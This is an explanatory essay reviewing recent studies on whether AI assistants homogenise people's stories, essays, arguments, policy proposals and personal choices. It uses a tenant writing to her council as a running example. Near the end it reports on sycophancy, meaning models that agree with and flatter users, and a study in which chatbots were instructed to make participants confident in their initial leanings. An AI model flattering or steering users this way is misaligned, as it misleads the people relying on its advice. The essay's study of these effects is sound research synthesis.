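Most experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with a group in which nobody does, but in a real city some people have it and others don't. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines such mixed groups. Participants wrote very short stories and proposed explanations for imaginary events. Some worked alone, some edited a draft by Qwen3, a language model from China, and some wrote a draft for the model to finish. The researchers also collected answers from the model alone, to represent people who copy its output without editing.

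One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People's answers included an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud passing in front of the galaxy and aliens sucking out the stars' energy. All three sample answers from the model involved dark matter, or something like it, drifting across the galaxy.

As more people used the AI, average quality rose and diversity generally fell, most steeply when they copied. Groups in which people and the model both contributed kept more of their diversity, but still less than people working alone. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the diversity of a mixed population as follows:

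D(x) = (1 − x)² D₀ + x² D₁ + 2x(1 − x) D₀₁

Here *x* is the share of people who use the assistant. D₀ is the average difference between the answers of two people who work alone, D₁ is the average for two users, and D₀₁ is the average for a user and a non-user. The formula weights each average by the probability that a random pair is of that kind.

Suppose the difference between two tenants is 1 if they name different policies and 0 if they name the same one. In a large population, 30% of unaided tenants name the cap, 20% the tax, 20% permits, and 10% each licensing, vouchers and council homes. Among aided tenants, 60% name permits, 30% the cap and 10% vouchers. The average difference is then 0.80 between two unaided tenants (D₀), 0.54 between two aided tenants (D₁) and 0.78 between an unaided tenant and an aided one (D₀₁). If half the tenants use the assistant, diversity falls from 0.80 to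 about 0.73. If the other half then start using it too, diversity falls to 0.54, a drop more than twice as large as the first.

Diversity can even rise at first. If an assistant always suggests the same remedy, and no unaided tenant would have thought of it, the early users add a new remedy. With D₁ at 0 and D₀₁ at 1, diversity peaks at 0.83 when a sixth of the tenants use the assistant, then falls, reaching zero when all of them do. A city could therefore find no loss of diversity in a trial with a few hundred residents and still lose most of it as more people use the assistant.

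The formula assumes that the number of people using the assistant doesn't affect which remedies their neighbours think of without it. If those neighbours read the users' letters in the local paper, they too could come up with fewer different remedies.

### What became alike in student essays

An overall similarity score doesn't show whether texts share claims, structure or wording. Inoshita and colleagues studied the structure of student essays rewritten by AI, but did not compare the essays' claims or wording. GPT-5 mini rewrote essays about car-free cities and the US electoral college, and GPT-5 scored the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 5 on features such as cohesion, depth of argument and number of viewpoints. The researchers then compared how much the scores varied within each set.

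Cohesion converged the most. The least cohesive third of the original essays averaged 2.09, and the most cohesive third averaged 3.49. After the model was simply asked to improve the essays, the averages were 4.07 and 4.12. Unusually organised essays became more conventional, while the most formulaic ones became slightly less so. Nobody checked the scores against human ratings of the same essays, so some of this may reflect how GPT-5 marks the prose of a closely related model.

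Variation in depth of argument fell by about half when the researchers asked for a general improvement or a free rewrite, but rose by 89% when they asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals.

Scores for the number of viewpoints varied more after the simple request and the free rewrite, but this doesn't mean the essays contained a wider range of viewpoints. If one rewritten essay scores 2 and another scores 4, the second might contain both of the first essay's viewpoints plus two that the model adds whenever it expands an argument. Two essays that both score 2 might also have no viewpoint in common. To find out whether the claims converged, researchers would have to match them across essays, as Kim and colleagues did with arguments.

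### Where the range held up or grew

People may produce similar work in experiments because they have little reason to be original. Jo and Raghavan tested this by paying some participants for originality and others for technical quality. In one experiment 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had access to GPT-5 mini.

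Most people with access to AI asked it for at least one complete draft, and the drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with "I woke up". But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged, and their edits restored much of the diversity. AI users paid for originality wrote more varied pitches than those paid for quality. They still used the model but kept less of its text. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. In both experiments, AI users paid for originality still produced less diverse writing than people who wrote alone.

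The tenant has no bonus for originality, and she may do better with a proposal that her neighbours also support.

AI can also widen what a single text contains. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which stories written without AI combined an average of 3.45 genres, compared with 4.07 in the group that left the most creative work to AI. The latter group's stories also relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. A tenant's letter could similarly mention more remedies but leave out the empty block next door. The source of the first idea seems to matter. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that stories by a chain of AI agents became more diverse when a person did the planning.

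### Scientists' untested hypotheses

A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain suggests that AI might increase the supply of ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists' backlog of untested hypotheses has grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) puts the share of respondents with a growing backlog at nearly half. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week.

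A backlog grows whenever hypotheses arrive faster than scientists test or discard them. If scientists in a laboratory think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, their backlog grows by two. It would grow by four if they thought of twelve and still tested eight, or if they thought of ten and tested only six. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI has helped less with laboratory work than with other research. Codreanu similarly told Gamble in an interview that tasks AI may not do well still limit discovery. It is therefore plausible that scientists are producing hypotheses faster but not testing them faster, though the survey can't rule out that testing has slowed.

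Even if scientists have more hypotheses, those hypotheses may not be more varied. Fifty variations on one mechanism would count as fifty hypotheses. If a thousand laboratories all had the same fifty, their field could be considering a narrower range of ideas than before, even though every laboratory had more hypotheses waiting to be tested.

Some scientists consult AI early enough for it to influence what they study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. These scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when they were working on a specific question, they usually brought the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. People who sign up for such a plan may rely on AI more than their colleagues.

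### Whether the narrowing builds up

The experiments last minutes or hours, but people may use assistants for years, and developers may train later models on what those people write. Peterson calls the long-run danger *knowledge collapse*, which Peter and colleagues describe as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes how this happens. First, models produce answers close to the centre of their training data. Second, people who rely on models mostly encounter that centre. Third, their own writing moves towards it. Fourth, developers use that writing to train models with a still narrower range. Peter and colleagues say convenience adds to the pressure, because an AI summary takes less effort to get than a library book.

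People can keep this cycle going even if they write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made, then writes an article about them. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, even though the list came from ChatGPT. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

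Whether rare ideas disappear depends largely on how many ideas people still supply themselves. Suppose licensing makes up 1% of the remedies in tenants' letters, and it appears half as often in each new model's suggestions as in the letters the model was trained on. If tenants take every remedy from the model, licensing falls to 0.5%, then 0.25%, and eventually disappears. If they take a fifth of their remedies from their own experience, and 1% of those are still licensing, its share levels off at about 0.33%.

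Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, reach a related result for writing style. In one version of their model, an author's style changes as follows:

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − αᵢ) pᵢ(t) + αᵢ [(1 − λᵢ) rᵢ + λᵢ q]

Here pᵢ is author *i*'s current style, expressed as the probabilities of using various words and constructions, rᵢ is the author's preferred style, and q is the AI model's style. The parameter αᵢ controls how fast the author adapts, and λᵢ controls how far they conform to q. The author's style eventually settles at (1 − λᵢ) rᵢ + λᵢ q.

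Suppose one author prefers contractions 80% of the time and another 20%, while the AI uses them 30% of the time. If both authors conform halfway, they end up at 55% and 25%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30. If both conform completely, they end up at 30% and the gap disappears. If they adapt more slowly, the gap still shrinks, but it takes longer.

Retraining the AI on the authors' text doesn't narrow the gap further in this model. If both authors have equal weight, the AI's style moves to the average of their preferences, 50%, and the authors settle at 65% and 35%, still 30 points apart. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that authors can remain different if each uses a personalised AI that learns from their own writing.

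The disagreement with knowledge collapse is about how AI models handle rare material. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that retraining accurately reproduces the average of the authors' styles. Knowledge collapse occurs only if models repeat rare ideas less often than people do, as in the licensing example. Peter and colleagues found that large post-trained models mention reform of landlordship less often than smaller base models, which suggests that such losses can happen but doesn't show that they accumulate from one generation of models to the next.

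Thejaswi and colleagues also assume that an author's preferred style, rᵢ, never changes, and they don't model ideas. The assumption would be harder to accept if rᵢ stood for the remedies a tenant would think of alone. After years of asking an assistant what to propose, she might stop noticing the empty flats that used to make her think of a tax.

Another safeguard is for people to notice when an AI's answer fails and look for a better one. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn for themselves or copy an AI that tracked the population's average. The simulations reproduced Rogers' paradox, an older finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on other people to discover what has changed. The paradox disappeared when people who had copied something that failed could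 then learn for themselves. But a missing option seldom produces a visible failure. If the council thanks the tenant for her letter about permits, she won't find out that it would have adopted a licensing scheme had she proposed one.

Some models of collapse concern effort rather than repetition. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises a model in which AI replaces the work people do to build up shared knowledge. The model's conclusion depends on how much less effort people make as AI takes over more of the work, which wasn't measured. The model also assumes that the categories of knowledge are fixed and that AI can't create general knowledge, both of which are becoming harder to defend. Even if an AI's discoveries kept society's total knowledge growing, it could still suggest the same six remedies to every tenant.

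### From stories to decisions

We can't infer from the experiments on stories how many options people lose when they make a decision. Two stories may become more alike because both now have a plot twist, without anyone losing an alternative, and letters about rents can differ in their examples, tone and arguments but still propose the same cap. An increase in similarity of a third of a standard deviation might therefore mean that people consider several fewer remedies, or just as many as before.

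Results from constrained idea generation are more relevant, because participants look for solutions to a stated problem, as people making real decisions do. But participants usually have only a few minutes and nothing at stake. Someone facing eviction may think about her options for weeks, ask friends and a lawyer, and reject suggestions that don't fit her case, while someone in a hurry to send a letter may take the first suggestion that sounds reasonable. Jo and Raghavan's results show that motives affect how much people converge, so researchers would need to study people making real decisions.

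The consequences also depend on how many people contribute to the discussion afterwards. Suppose 10% of people would think of licensing without an assistant, but only 1% would with one. If a thousand assistant users wrote to the council, about ten letters would still mention licensing, and an attentive official might notice. In a committee of ten, the chance that at least one member thinks of it would fall from 65% to just under 10%.

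## Which policy and economic options assistants offer

If most of a city's residents use the same few models, the options those models leave out matter to everyone. Researchers can look for these omissions without recruiting users. They ask a model the same open question many times, extract the proposals from its answers, and compare how often each proposal appears there and in a baseline.

These audits need many answers because models choose their words partly at random. If a model mentions landlord licensing in 2% of its answers about rents, a tenant who asks once will almost certainly not see it, but a researcher who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. The useful result is therefore how often a model offers an option, rather than whether it can.

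The baseline determines what an audit can show. Comparing a post-trained model with its base model shows what post-training changed. Comparing it with human writers shows whether it offers a narrower range of options than people do, and comparing it with a web search shows what someone might lose by switching from search to the model.

### Climate change and poverty

Peter and colleagues audited 29 models on climate change. From each of eight open model families, such as Llama and Qwen, they took a small base model, a post-trained version of about the same size and a larger post-trained model. They added four fast, cheap models from leading companies and ClimateGPT, a model trained to answer climate questions. Their 64 prompts combined different adjectives, nouns and goals. One, for example, asked for a one-sentence answer giving the "most promising" concrete "pathway" to resolve the climate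 crisis. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, which produced 92,800 answers.

GPT-5 mini extracted keywords from the answers. The researchers sorted a sample of 12,000 keywords into 48 topics, partly by hand, and a program assigned each remaining keyword to the topic of the keywords most similar to it. When the researchers checked the program's assignments, nearly nine in ten were correct.

Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy more often than base models did, and socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems less often. For instance, a base version of Gemma 2 called for "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level", while the post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture. The four models from leading companies mostly followed the same pattern, except on nuclear power. Mentions of it became less common after post-training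 in the open families, but the leading companies' models mentioned it much more often. They also promoted carbon pricing more than the other models did.

The researchers repeated the audit with questions about poverty and homelessness, using the eight small base models and the eight large post-trained ones. The average embedding distance between keywords fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the post-trained ones. Basic income and retraining became more common, while pension reform and reform of landlordship became less common. Peter and colleagues argue that this shift matters because basic income gives tenants money but leaves causes of homelessness such as predatory evictions in place.

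### How large the changes were

For each topic, the researchers estimated *p*, the probability that an answer mentions it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β + γ + δ

Here α is the typical level for base models, β is the effect of using a post-trained model instead, γ accounts for differences between model families, and δ accounts for differences between prompts. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so e^β is an odds ratio. For renewable energy, β was 3.8 for large post-trained models compared with small base models, an odds ratio of about 45.

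This odds ratio measures a change in odds, not probability, so it doesn't mean that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, as Peter and colleagues describe it. A topic that appears in 10% of answers has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 5, which is a probability of 83%, so the topic becomes about eight times as common. A topic that starts at 50% would rise to 98%, which is less than double. No topic that already appears in more than 2% of answers can become 50 times as common, because it would have to appear in more than 100% of them.

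The table applies the estimates to a topic that initially appears in 10% of answers. The 10% is illustrative, since each topic has its own starting share.

| Topic | β | Odds ratio | Share of answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 3.8 | 45 | 83% |
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 27 | 75% |
| Retraining | 2.4 | 11 | 55% |
| Landlordship reform | −3.1 | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

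These changes are still very large, but they combine the effects of post-training and model size, because the audit included no large base models. Comparing the small base models with post-trained models of similar size separates the two effects. In the climate audit, that comparison also showed renewable energy rising and the socio-political and economic topics falling, though the rise in renewable energy was smaller. The poverty audit had no small post-trained models, so it can't show how much of the drop in landlordship reform came from post-training.

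### What the climate and poverty prompts measured

Base models can't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers gave them an opening to continue, which began "If I had to describe". This wording invites a personal opinion, and some of the base models' answers read like blog posts. They included a claim that economic growth is bad for the climate and a vision of a world in which everybody ate plants. Some of the variety that seemed to disappear after post-training may therefore have come from the opening.

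The word "concrete" led two post-trained models to give answers about the building material. One, asked for the best concrete solution to survive climate change, recommended a reinforced concrete structure. The other, asked for 15 ideas on long-term sustainability, included low-carbon cement and zero-carbon concrete mixes.

The topic labels can also make the losses sound more specific than they are. Typical keywords under "socio-political approaches" were "collective action", "systemic change" and "political will", none of which is a measure a government could adopt. "Alternative economic systems" included green finance as well as basic income. A drop in these topics may therefore mean that models use fewer political phrases without proposing fewer policies.

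The poverty topics are closer to real options. The landlordship reform topic covered changes to landlord law, community-based landlords and the abolition of private landlords. A licensing scheme would fit that topic, but rent control, limits on evictions and the reuse of vacant properties each had their own. The results for the tenant's rent cap and her tax on empty flats could therefore have been quite different from those for her licensing scheme.

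The biggest limitation is that the prompts asked for one best solution in one sentence. An adviser who thinks renewable energy is the best answer to climate change should say so every time, even if she could name 20 others. The audit shows which options come first, which matters for inline suggestions because they have room for only one or two. It tells us less about chats in which someone asks for a full list. But a longer list may not bring back the political proposals. In the set of 15 ideas that included the concrete mixes, only one, on carbon pricing and climate policy, was mainly about policy. The rest were mostly engineering projects, such as heat pumps and electric vehicle charging.

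### Newspaper debates

Kim and colleagues used essays written by people as their baseline. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which editors invited several writers to answer the same question. They also collected 448 longer essays from 61 *Boston Review* forums. They then gave the same questions to five models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

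Another model extracted the main argument of each essay and judged which ones substantially overlapped. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human writers had the higher rate in 58 of the 61 forums. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap, since it persisted in six forums published between May 2025 and February 2026, after the training cut-offs of three of the models.

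One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to make everything sterile. Two of the nine human writers argued roughly the same thing. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that peace comes from accepting life's messiness.

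The comparison makes the gap look larger than it would be between a model and ordinary people. Editors choose contributors partly because they disagree, so nine invited writers will probably make more distinct arguments than nine random readers. The debates are a fair baseline for someone who reads an AI's answer instead of a newspaper, but too high a baseline for someone who would otherwise have written alone.

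The researchers also sampled several essays from each model but reduced each model's essays to one representative argument before comparing them, which removed any less typical arguments. The 3.4% therefore shows that different companies' models tend to give the same typical answer, but not how many answers each model can give.

The models also supported their arguments in similar ways. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a specific case or proposed a specific measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. Models more often made general points, which are less useful to a council even if it agrees with them. One such point was that a security breach harms the public as well as the company.

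### Asking for different arguments

In a further test, the researchers told each model to write as many essays as there were human writers and make them as different as possible. The unique rate rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But a typical model still produced about half of the people's distinct main arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini.

All five models together produced 73.9% of the human writers' arguments, even though they wrote around 27 essays per debate, compared with an average of about five human writers. They produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. In the *Boston Review* forums, the pooled models missed more than a third of the arguments.

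Between 40% and 52% of each model's varied arguments in the *New York Times* debates matched nothing the human writers had said. Some of these could widen a debate. One was that Americans are careful at home but careless in public, which none of the nine people writing about cleanliness had argued. It seems a reasonable point and might lead a city to put more sinks in its stations. Kim and colleagues measured the variety of arguments but not their quality, so their results don't show how many of the new ones are worth considering.

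### Comments to regulators

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before they make it final, and the comments can change the rule. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies. Among the comments they matched to newly added provisions, agencies copied the commenter's wording into the final rule 26% of the time.

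They then asked five models how each of 558 proposed rules should change and compared the claims in the answers with 43,371 claims from real comments. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

| Share of claims that | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the proposal outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
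| Make a normative argument, about what is right or fair | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Draw on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 mini rarely proposed dropping a rule, although that is one of an agency's options. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of the same caution on yes-or-no questions, where 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of people's essays.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap. "How should this rule change?" assumes that the rule will go ahead in some form, whereas people can write to an agency to oppose a rule outright. People who object to a rule also have more reason to write than people who don't mind it, so real comments may show more opposition than there is among the public. It would be fairer to also ask models whether the agency should adopt the rule at all.

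The lack of first-hand experience is less surprising, since a model has no workplace and can't honestly describe an accident there. The important question is whether a nurse who drafts her comment with an assistant still adds what she has seen on the ward. We can't tell from the audit, because nobody in it wrote with the models.

The models' claims touched on 78–99% of the provisions in a proposal, while the human commenters on that proposal together touched on 46%. An assistant could therefore draw someone's attention to a clause that nobody else had noticed. But between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were on a topic that commenters had raised and made a point that no commenter had made. As with the debates, some of these points may be useful additions and others may be generic.

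When a model's claim did address the same point as a person's, the two claims sometimes conflicted. For four of the five models, agreement was lowest with labour unions, and for four it was highest with government bodies. Unions write about safety more than anything else, but only 6% of the models' claims concerned safety. An agency that used a model to anticipate objections could therefore miss the ones workers would raise.

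Models may offer more specific options when they have more information about a problem. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the recommendations from ten Chinese papers on social security and gave the rest of each paper to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Three experts ranked the models' recommendations and the original ones without knowing their sources. DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers, the human researchers usually came second and GPT-4o usually came last.

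In a paper on delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 added options that the human researchers had not mentioned, including higher pensions for people who stay insured for ten years and self-service terminals at delivery stations. It left out two of theirs, one on the minimum years of pension contributions and one on outpatient insurance. Reading both lists would have given a policymaker more options than reading either alone.

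The rankings may favour the models, though. Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human researchers' paragraphs into bullet points so that all the recommendations looked alike. Human experts checked that the bullet points kept the original meaning, but condensing can remove detail, and the study found that detail was one of the main strengths of DeepSeek-R1's own recommendations.

### Do different companies' models offer the same options?

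Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different companies give similar answers, so people who use different assistants may not cover a much wider range of options between them than people who all use the same one. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real ChatGPT conversations. The average embedding similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

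Jiang and colleagues noted that random pairs of answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but these pairs mostly answered different requests, so they would have had little in common whoever wrote them. In a later critique, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

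An average of 0.71 between two companies' models is therefore about what we would expect if their answers contained different ideas. At an average of 0.82, many of the ideas are probably the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also found some real repetition. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, 61.2% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8, compared with 20–32% of pairs with different ideas.

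Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When the answers are grouped by idea, a river appears in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, so the models' combined answers were less diverse than an even split between two metaphors. Many of the less common metaphors, such as a glacier and a candle, came from answers that listed several.

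People may also say "river" more often than anything else, since the metaphor goes back at least to the ancient Greeks. Neither study had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the answers they had paid people to write came from AI. Time also drew some of the least diverse metaphors of the 12 subjects they tested, so the models' metaphors would probably vary more on other subjects.

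Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that different companies' models offer the same options, because they compared arguments instead of overall similarity and included a human baseline. All five models agreed about cleanliness, an overlap that would matter if residents used different assistants to write to their council.

Wright and colleagues measured how many different claims each model makes about a topic. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics and extracted 70 million claims from the responses. GPT-5, the most diverse model, produced an effective number of about 2,620 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 in the top web search results. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 had the largest gains in diversity over their predecessors, so models don't inevitably become narrower.

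The search baseline included up to 40 web pages per topic, and few people read that many. Someone who would otherwise read only the first result might well find more claims in a model's answer.

### Why models favour common answers

Models may offer similar options partly because they learn from similar text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share sources of training data, or may train their models on text that other models wrote. The researchers couldn't test this because companies keep the details of their training private. If a proposal is rare in the text that models share, every model will have few examples of it.

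Post-training can then make common proposals still more common, and a small but consistent preference can nearly eliminate an option that nobody judged to be bad. Developers often train an assistant to produce answers that score well on a *reward model*, which learns from people's ratings to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Suppose an assistant initially recommends a rent cap three times as often as a licensing scheme. If the cap scores slightly better and each round of training doubles its odds relative to licensing, the assistant will recommend it 24 times as often after three rounds.

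Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators for this preference, some of them reward models and others language models acting as judges. They compared essays whose main argument other writers had also made with essays whose main argument was unique. Among the human essays, the evaluators favoured the shared arguments in 59–75% of debates, although the lowest figure could be due to chance. The pattern was similar for essays by models.

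No people rated the essays in this test, so it doesn't show that human raters prefer common arguments. Some of the evaluators were trained on human ratings, so their preference for common arguments may reflect a human one, or it may have arisen in training. Common arguments may also be common because they are good. An evaluator that scored only the quality of the argument also gave them higher scores, though by a smaller margin than most of the others. To show that the preference causes narrow output, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with a reward that favours common arguments and one without, and compare their proposals.

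Reward models also seem to be less accurate when people disagree. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer or pair of answers in part of their dataset. The reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when the raters' tastes differed, even among answers of similar overall quality. If half of a city's residents would love a licensing scheme and half would hate it, a single score can't represent both groups. An assistant trained on such scores may learn to suggest something that everyone finds acceptable.

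Larger models may also give less varied answers. Wright and colleagues found that small models produced the most varied claims, followed by medium-sized and then large ones. They suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text, which could make them repeat the same claims whenever a topic comes up. This fits the climate audit, in which the large post-trained models had a narrower spread of keywords than the small ones.

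The wording of a request can also narrow the answers. Spangher and colleagues think that the legal language of a proposed rule steers a model towards the way lawyers and officials write, and therefore towards procedural arguments. They didn't test this directly. An easy test would be to describe the same rule in plain language and count the kinds of argument the model produces. If they are right, a tenant who pastes the council's consultation document into a chat will get more official-sounding proposals than one who describes what has happened to her rent.

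Missing information may be another cause. When Spangher and colleagues gave GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that matched a human claim rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. Asking it to write on behalf of groups such as unions raised the share only to 20.3%. A model may be able to write that unions care about safety but lack the information to identify which machine is injuring people. Wright and colleagues also found that models produced more varied claims when given search results.

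### What reaches the user

Audits usually ask a model a question without any other context, but people use assistants that may search the web, remember earlier conversations or follow instructions added by the developer, any of which can change the options that appear. Inline suggestions also depend on the user's draft, so a tenant who has already written about licensing will probably see more about it, even if the model would rarely mention it unprompted.

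No audit shows which options users went on to consider. In the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the models' typical arguments overlapped with a point made by at least one human writer. An answer containing such an argument could give one user a second option and stop another from looking further, but the audit result would be the same.

Audits can still make experiments with users more precise by identifying in advance which options to look for. Researchers could audit an assistant on housing policy, list the remedies it rarely offers, and then check whether people who write with it think of those remedies less often than people who write alone. If the assistant rarely suggested landlord licensing but both groups thought of it equally often, that omission would not have narrowed its users' options on that point.

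## Personal choices made with an assistant's advice or handed to it

People also use assistants for decisions about their own lives. The tenant whose rent has gone up could bargain with her landlord, take in a flatmate, move somewhere cheaper, or pay the increase and spend less on other things. She might use an assistant to look up information, ask it for advice, or have an agent find a flat and arrange the move. The more of the decision she hands over, the less she needs to think of alternatives herself.

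### Searching with an assistant

The wording of a search can exclude options before the assistant replies. If a tenant types "cheap flats near the station", she has already settled on moving, and the most relevant answer is a list of flats. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) describes a similar problem with beliefs. People tend to choose search terms that fit what they already believe, and tools built for relevance return information that fits those terms. This *narrow search effect* can occur even if everyone who types the same words gets the same results.

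People's beliefs only weakly influenced how they worded their searches. When 768 people wrote search terms on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The correlation between a term's direction and the person's earlier belief was between 0.13 and 0.24. In the studies that included the question, only 5–11% of people said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed.

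The wording had a larger effect on people's beliefs. In one study, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Views on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime ended up about half a standard deviation apart depending on the query, although the answers acknowledged the other side. The wording can also affect people's choices. In another study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

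Leung and Urminsky then looked for a remedy. Having people search a second time did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Asking them beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their view helped more, cutting the gap between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

The last study changed the tool without requiring users to do anything differently. In it, 793 people wrote their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. One version of a chatbot gave the most relevant answer, while another gave a balanced answer of about the same length with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answers viewed older people's mental abilities more favorably, by 0.58 points, and found the answers just as useful and relevant.

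This result shows that broader answers change people's beliefs, but not that people had more possibilities in mind. An answer that emphasised the advantages of age could have had the same effect. Participants rated their beliefs on a scale between two poles, whereas the tenant has at least four options. A balanced reply to her search might set out the pros and cons of moving without mentioning a flatmate. She needs an answer that adds the options her question left out. Nobody in these studies listed alternatives.

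Assistants may also change how people word their questions. In 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people choose between pairs of cars using either a conventional search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). The GPT-3.5 group made fewer but more complex queries. On a search engine, people often look up one car and one feature at a time, but they can ask a language model which of two cars has more cargo space for its length. That question saves effort, but it names both cars, so the answer need not mention a third. The experiment can't show whether people lose options this way, because each task had only two.

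People often keep browsing after they ask a chatbot, which might bring back some of the variety. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, recorded the browsing of 308 people in the United States. They measured how concentrated people's visits to other websites were with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

HHI = Σ s²

where each *s* is one site's share of the visits. The index is 1 if every visit goes to the same site. Someone who makes three-quarters of her visits to one site and a quarter to another scores 0.625.

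In the five minutes after a query, the average was 0.639 for chatbots and 0.644 for the same people's searches. Over whole browsing sessions the order reversed, with 0.634 for chatbots and 0.630 for search. These differences are tiny. Gholami and colleagues write in their introduction that traffic after chatbot queries is "systematically less concentrated", but they describe the result better in their abstract, where they say only that the traffic is no more concentrated.

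People visited about 6 sites in a session when they used a chatbot without a search engine, compared with 17 when they used only search and 21 when they used both. But the chatbot-only sessions were shorter, and when the researchers compared sessions by the same person and adjusted for length, the difference between chatbot-only and search-only sessions was no longer statistically significant. In a larger panel, people visited more sites each week after they started using a chatbot, but they may have started because they had a complicated problem to research and would have visited more sites anyway.

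Counting websites is also a poor way to measure how many options people consider, because one page might list ten ways to afford a higher rent and ten pages might all contain the same suggestion.

### Taking its advice

A user who asks for advice often reveals what she wants to hear. Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which is called *sycophancy*, so an assistant might strengthen whatever idea the user started with. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on 1,510 people in the United States, using 30 decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices.

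Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose without help. For others they chatted for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had either ordinary instructions or instructions to make the participant feel confident about their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the choices using this equation:

Choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·T·Up + β₂·T·Down

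With the ordinary instructions, chatting with the AI moved people who leaned up 0.113 standard deviations downward and people who leaned down 0.103 upward. Together, these shifts narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.216, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

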